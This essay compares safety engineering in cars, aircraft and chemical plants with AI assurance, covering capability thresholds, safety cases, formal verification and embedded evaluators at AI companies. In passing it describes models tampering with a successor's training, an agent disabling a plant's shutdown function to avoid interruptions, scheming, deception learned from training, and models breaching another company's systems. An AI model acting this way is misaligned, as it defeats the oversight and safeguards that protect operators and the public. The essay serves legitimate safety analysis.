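The car industry has met a milder form of this problem. ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a component before knowing which car it will go into, by assuming how it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear wheels only, or in a mixture of positions. They found analysing all these arrangements harder than analysing one actual car. A motor has only a few possible arrangements, whereas a language model has more uses than anyone could list.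 Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through the eight steps for some representative applications. This would show whether the usual safeguards are adequate for those applications, but not for others.

The same reasoning explains why the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. Hazards are in the environment, so a program is safe or dangerous only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. Ariane 4's guidance software was harmless in that rocket but dangerous when engineers reused it in another. A language model that confuses two chemicals with similar names might spoil a school essay or cause an explosion, depending on how its answer is used. Software should still have some general qualities, just as the metal in an engine should be sound whatever the engine is for. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns only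 these general qualities.

However, a developer knows its own networks, staff and tools, so it can take the first five steps for agents it uses internally. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise inside the company, long before a release. For example, a model might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has begun to examine internal use. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

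### Capability thresholds and integrity levels

Developers cannot start from a hazard, so they usually start from what a model can do. McDermid and colleagues describe the framework that Google DeepMind published in 2024, which set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model might pose a greater risk without extra safeguards. The levels covered models that could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves, help people develop biological threats, automate cyberattacks, or greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework at the time covered cyberattacks, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

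Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see such levels as a possible counterpart to SILs. Both are grades that determine how much protection a system needs, but engineers derive them in opposite directions:

| | Safety integrity level | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A hazard at a particular plant | A model's performance in tests |
| Question | How rarely must this function fail? | What safeguards does so capable a model need? |
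| Result | A permitted failure probability | A set of safeguards |
| Reason to revise it | The plant or its hazards change | A new model can do more |

McDermid and colleagues point out that a capability is not a hazard, since a model that can pay for its own computers might use them to draw cats or search for signs of cancer. They compare the capability thresholds with what aircraft engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. The ability to speed up AI research could also be a common cause of the other dangers, because it could make them all arrive sooner.

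Developers cannot work out from a threshold how often a safeguard can be allowed to fail. For biological weapons, they would need to know how many people will try to make them. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a known pathogen with a model's help, and one in 100 of those it helps would succeed. Without safeguards, there would be one attack a year. If society would tolerate one attack every 10,000 years, the safeguards must fail for no more than one in 10,000 of these people. If each person can try 100 wordings, and the safeguards fail independently each time, they must fail on no more than one attempt in a million.

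The best reason for using thresholds is that nobody has reliable figures for the first two quantities. If a model lacks the information needed to help, it does not matter how many people ask. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. They consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. But a developer can use such an argument only while its model is below the threshold, and only if tests reveal what the model can do. Above the threshold, the developer needs the failure rate, which the framework does not supply.

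DeepMind's 2024 framework called for a safety case at one of its higher levels, aimed at keeping incidents below a prescribed number. McDermid and colleagues object that for the most severe harms, any number above zero seems unacceptable. They suggest counting an incident whenever a safeguard is triggered, in a system where several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. Developers would then have events common enough to measure, but they would still need evidence that one cleverly worded request could not defeat all the safeguards at once.

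### An agent that changes settings at a chemical plant

A SIL allocation is possible for an agent with a narrow enough job, such as one that can only read a plant's instruments and set the feed rate and cooling of one reactor.

The company first needs a tolerable accident rate. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the highest risk that the industry routinely accepts from a single source at about a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. If people are near the vessel so rarely that only one burst in ten would kill someone, the vessel may burst at most 0.001 times a year.

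Suppose the agent changes the settings 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and one change in 10,000 is dangerous. The shutdown function must then deal with 0.73 dangerous changes a year, so its probability of failure on demand may be at most

0.001 / 0.73 = 0.0014.

This is within SIL 2, which an ordinary shutdown system can achieve. But if 1,000 plants used the same agent and each only just met the limit, one vessel would burst every year on average. One update to the model could also make dangerous changes more common at all 1,000 plants in the same week.

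To support the figure of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs 30,000 representative changes without a dangerous one, which would take about four years at one plant. A good simulator would be quicker. Staff would also have to recognise dangerous changes that did no harm. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who jumps out of a car's path. The car's records show that it kept the required two metres away, so the near miss does not appear as a problem. An operator who quietly reverses one of the agent's changes could hide a failure in the same way.

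Now suppose the company gives the agent email, internet access and the computer engineers use to program the shutdown function, and asks it to make the plant more profitable. The hazards then extend beyond the reactor. The agent might order the wrong chemical, rewrite a maintenance procedure or break into a supplier's network. The rate of dangerous actions depends on which tasks the agent takes on, so last month's rate may be a poor predictor of next month's. More generally, Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operating conditions except in narrow applications.

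The multiplication is also no longer valid, because the agent now has access to the equipment meant to stop it. Suppose that in one out of 100 dangerous changes, the agent has already switched off the shutdown function because the function kept interrupting production. The vessel would then burst about 0.008 times a year, eight times the limit, and a more reliable valve would hardly reduce that rate.

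Feakins and colleagues also point out that if an agent had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite, so multiplying it by the probability would give no useful answer. British safety law usually handles difficult trade-offs by requiring companies to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the loss were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so the rule would set no point at which a company had done enough.

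The company can use its calculation again if it removes the agent's access to the shutdown function and gives the agent separate, limited jobs. But the company would then lose much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose agent attractive.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI". They observe that as AI takes over more of a system, developers depend more on making the model itself trustworthy, which they think is backwards. Their best argument is that engineers know how to build guards, partitions and fail-safe equipment, but nobody knows exactly how a trained model works. They compare correcting a model's faults by further training to letting a fox guard the henhouse.

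This is convincing for the agent with two settings but less so for an agent that does office work, because the guard would often be another AI system that its developer must also align.

Other researchers build safety cases about the model. Feakins and colleagues report that most of this work follows 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. A typical case is an argument that the model cannot do some kind of serious harm, or that the developer's controls would stop it. This approach is attractive because every customer inherits the model's faults. A chemical company cannot find out whether a model behaves well only when its input looks like a test, so the developer has to investigate.

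Feakins and colleagues, themselves safety specialists, think these cases use the name but leave out much of the method. Many argue only that a finished model has passed its tests, whereas engineers trust an aircraft because of decisions made throughout its design as well as its test flights. One published example claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but it offers only test results as support and no argument connecting them to the claim. Some papers also count only harms involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm.

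Their own outline adds evidence from development and from monitoring after release. Their example of risk reduction is work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer would then have to decide whether to accept the scheming that remained. Researchers designed the tests to provoke scheming, so these figures are not the rates to expect in ordinary work, and a company could not use them in the equation for the chemical plant.

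Test results can also mislead. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A developer who trains a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, turning an evident failure into a hidden one.

Safety cases do not have a strong record. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) favours them but reports criticism that there is little robust evidence of their effectiveness. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan showed that they can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues propose a single case that covers ethics, the whole system, any purpose-built models and any general-purpose model. This is a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, because the analysis of the system would determine how much the model's developer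 has to show, but it works only if there is a defined system to analyse.

### Proofs, or a halt

A proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, including those no tester would think of. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe" AI, and a related programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. A world model would describe the environment, a formal specification would define what is safe, and a verifier would check that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. The idea is more practical now that AI systems can produce long formal proofs in hours.

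Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal deals explicitly with only three of the eight steps (1, 4 and 7). It leaves out hazard analysis, the validation of requirements and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important steps and the most likely to go wrong. The aircraft record supports them, since the worst accidents came from bad requirements, not poor verification. Better verification would still fill a gap for AI where someone can write the world model, as chemists can with equations for a reactor. Nobody can write such a model of everyone who might receive an agent's emails.

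The MIRI essay argues that no present method is adequate and that companies should not build superintelligent AI until one is. It takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the median estimate of its probability from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. It compares this with the limit set by Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who resolved to leave if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The essay estimates that an international ban might reduce the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research might reduce it by another factor of 10. With both measures and the ban at its most effective, a 5% risk would fall to 5 in 100,000, about 17 times Compton's limit.

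These figures are opinions, whereas Compton's colleagues could settle the matter with a physical calculation. The engineer concedes in the essay that the survey covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, and that the comparison ignores the benefits of AI. Although these are good reasons to distrust the number, they do little to justify carrying on regardless. Safety regulators do not normally treat an unknown failure probability as a low one. British nuclear inspectors, for example, expect operators to justify any reliability they claim for a computer-based safety system. When the engineer wrote the essay, no major AI company was known to have published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

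### A forecast from October 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby disagreed with that emphasis, partly because they expected slow progress. In October 2025 they wrote that AI would need real intelligence to threaten society as a whole, and that "current technology is a long way from delivering that". They called the focus on such threats a distraction and wanted policy to concentrate on systems only slightly more capable than those already available.

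That forecast now looks wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment from November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. OpenAI's models had also breached another company's systems during testing. DeepMind's 2024 list included faster AI research and automated cyberattacks, and an ordinary hazard analysis should now cover both.

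The case for outside guards still applies to general-purpose agents, because it depends on how little engineers understand about a model, however capable the model is. The guards have to be better for a capable agent, though, since it may look for a way around them. Bloomfield and Rushby's concern about more ordinary harm also still applies, because a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system, even if it is not superintelligent.

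### Assessors inside the companies

Aviation has had time to learn from its mistakes because new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years, and 19 years separated DO-178B from DO-178C. Reviewers of AI systems have less time. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of a February report by Anthropic, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. By July, the British government's testers were already working with Claude Mythos 5.

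Outside groups have tested early versions of OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company also give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar.

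Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and office space. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these projects. The table compares them with the designated engineering representatives (DERs) who review aircraft software for the FAA.

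| | DER | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Check evidence against DO-178's objectives | Assess the company's risks | Find out whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Review internal tests of models' behaviour |
| Duration | The whole project | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who approves the product | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

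SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time and that METR has too few people. The November assessment took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff.

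The criticism about independence would apply even more strongly to aviation, where designated engineering representatives (DERs) usually work for the manufacturer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But DERs have a written list of objectives and a regulator that can ground an aircraft. The AI companies' schemes have neither, which is a more serious weakness than the assessors' friendships.

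Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial substitute for the written objectives. The developer would make specific safety claims, and the assessors would try to confirm or refute them. But if the developer chooses the claims without a hazard analysis, it may leave out the most important one.

Publication is another point of conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,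 explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected them.

METR's access was still useful, because only a reader of both the public and private versions could have noticed how much confidence the public wording had added. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. From one of its indicators, METR calculated 1.97.

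OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

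The limits on conversation matter because the main argument for DERs is their inside knowledge, and an assessor who needs permission to talk to the engineers has much less of it.
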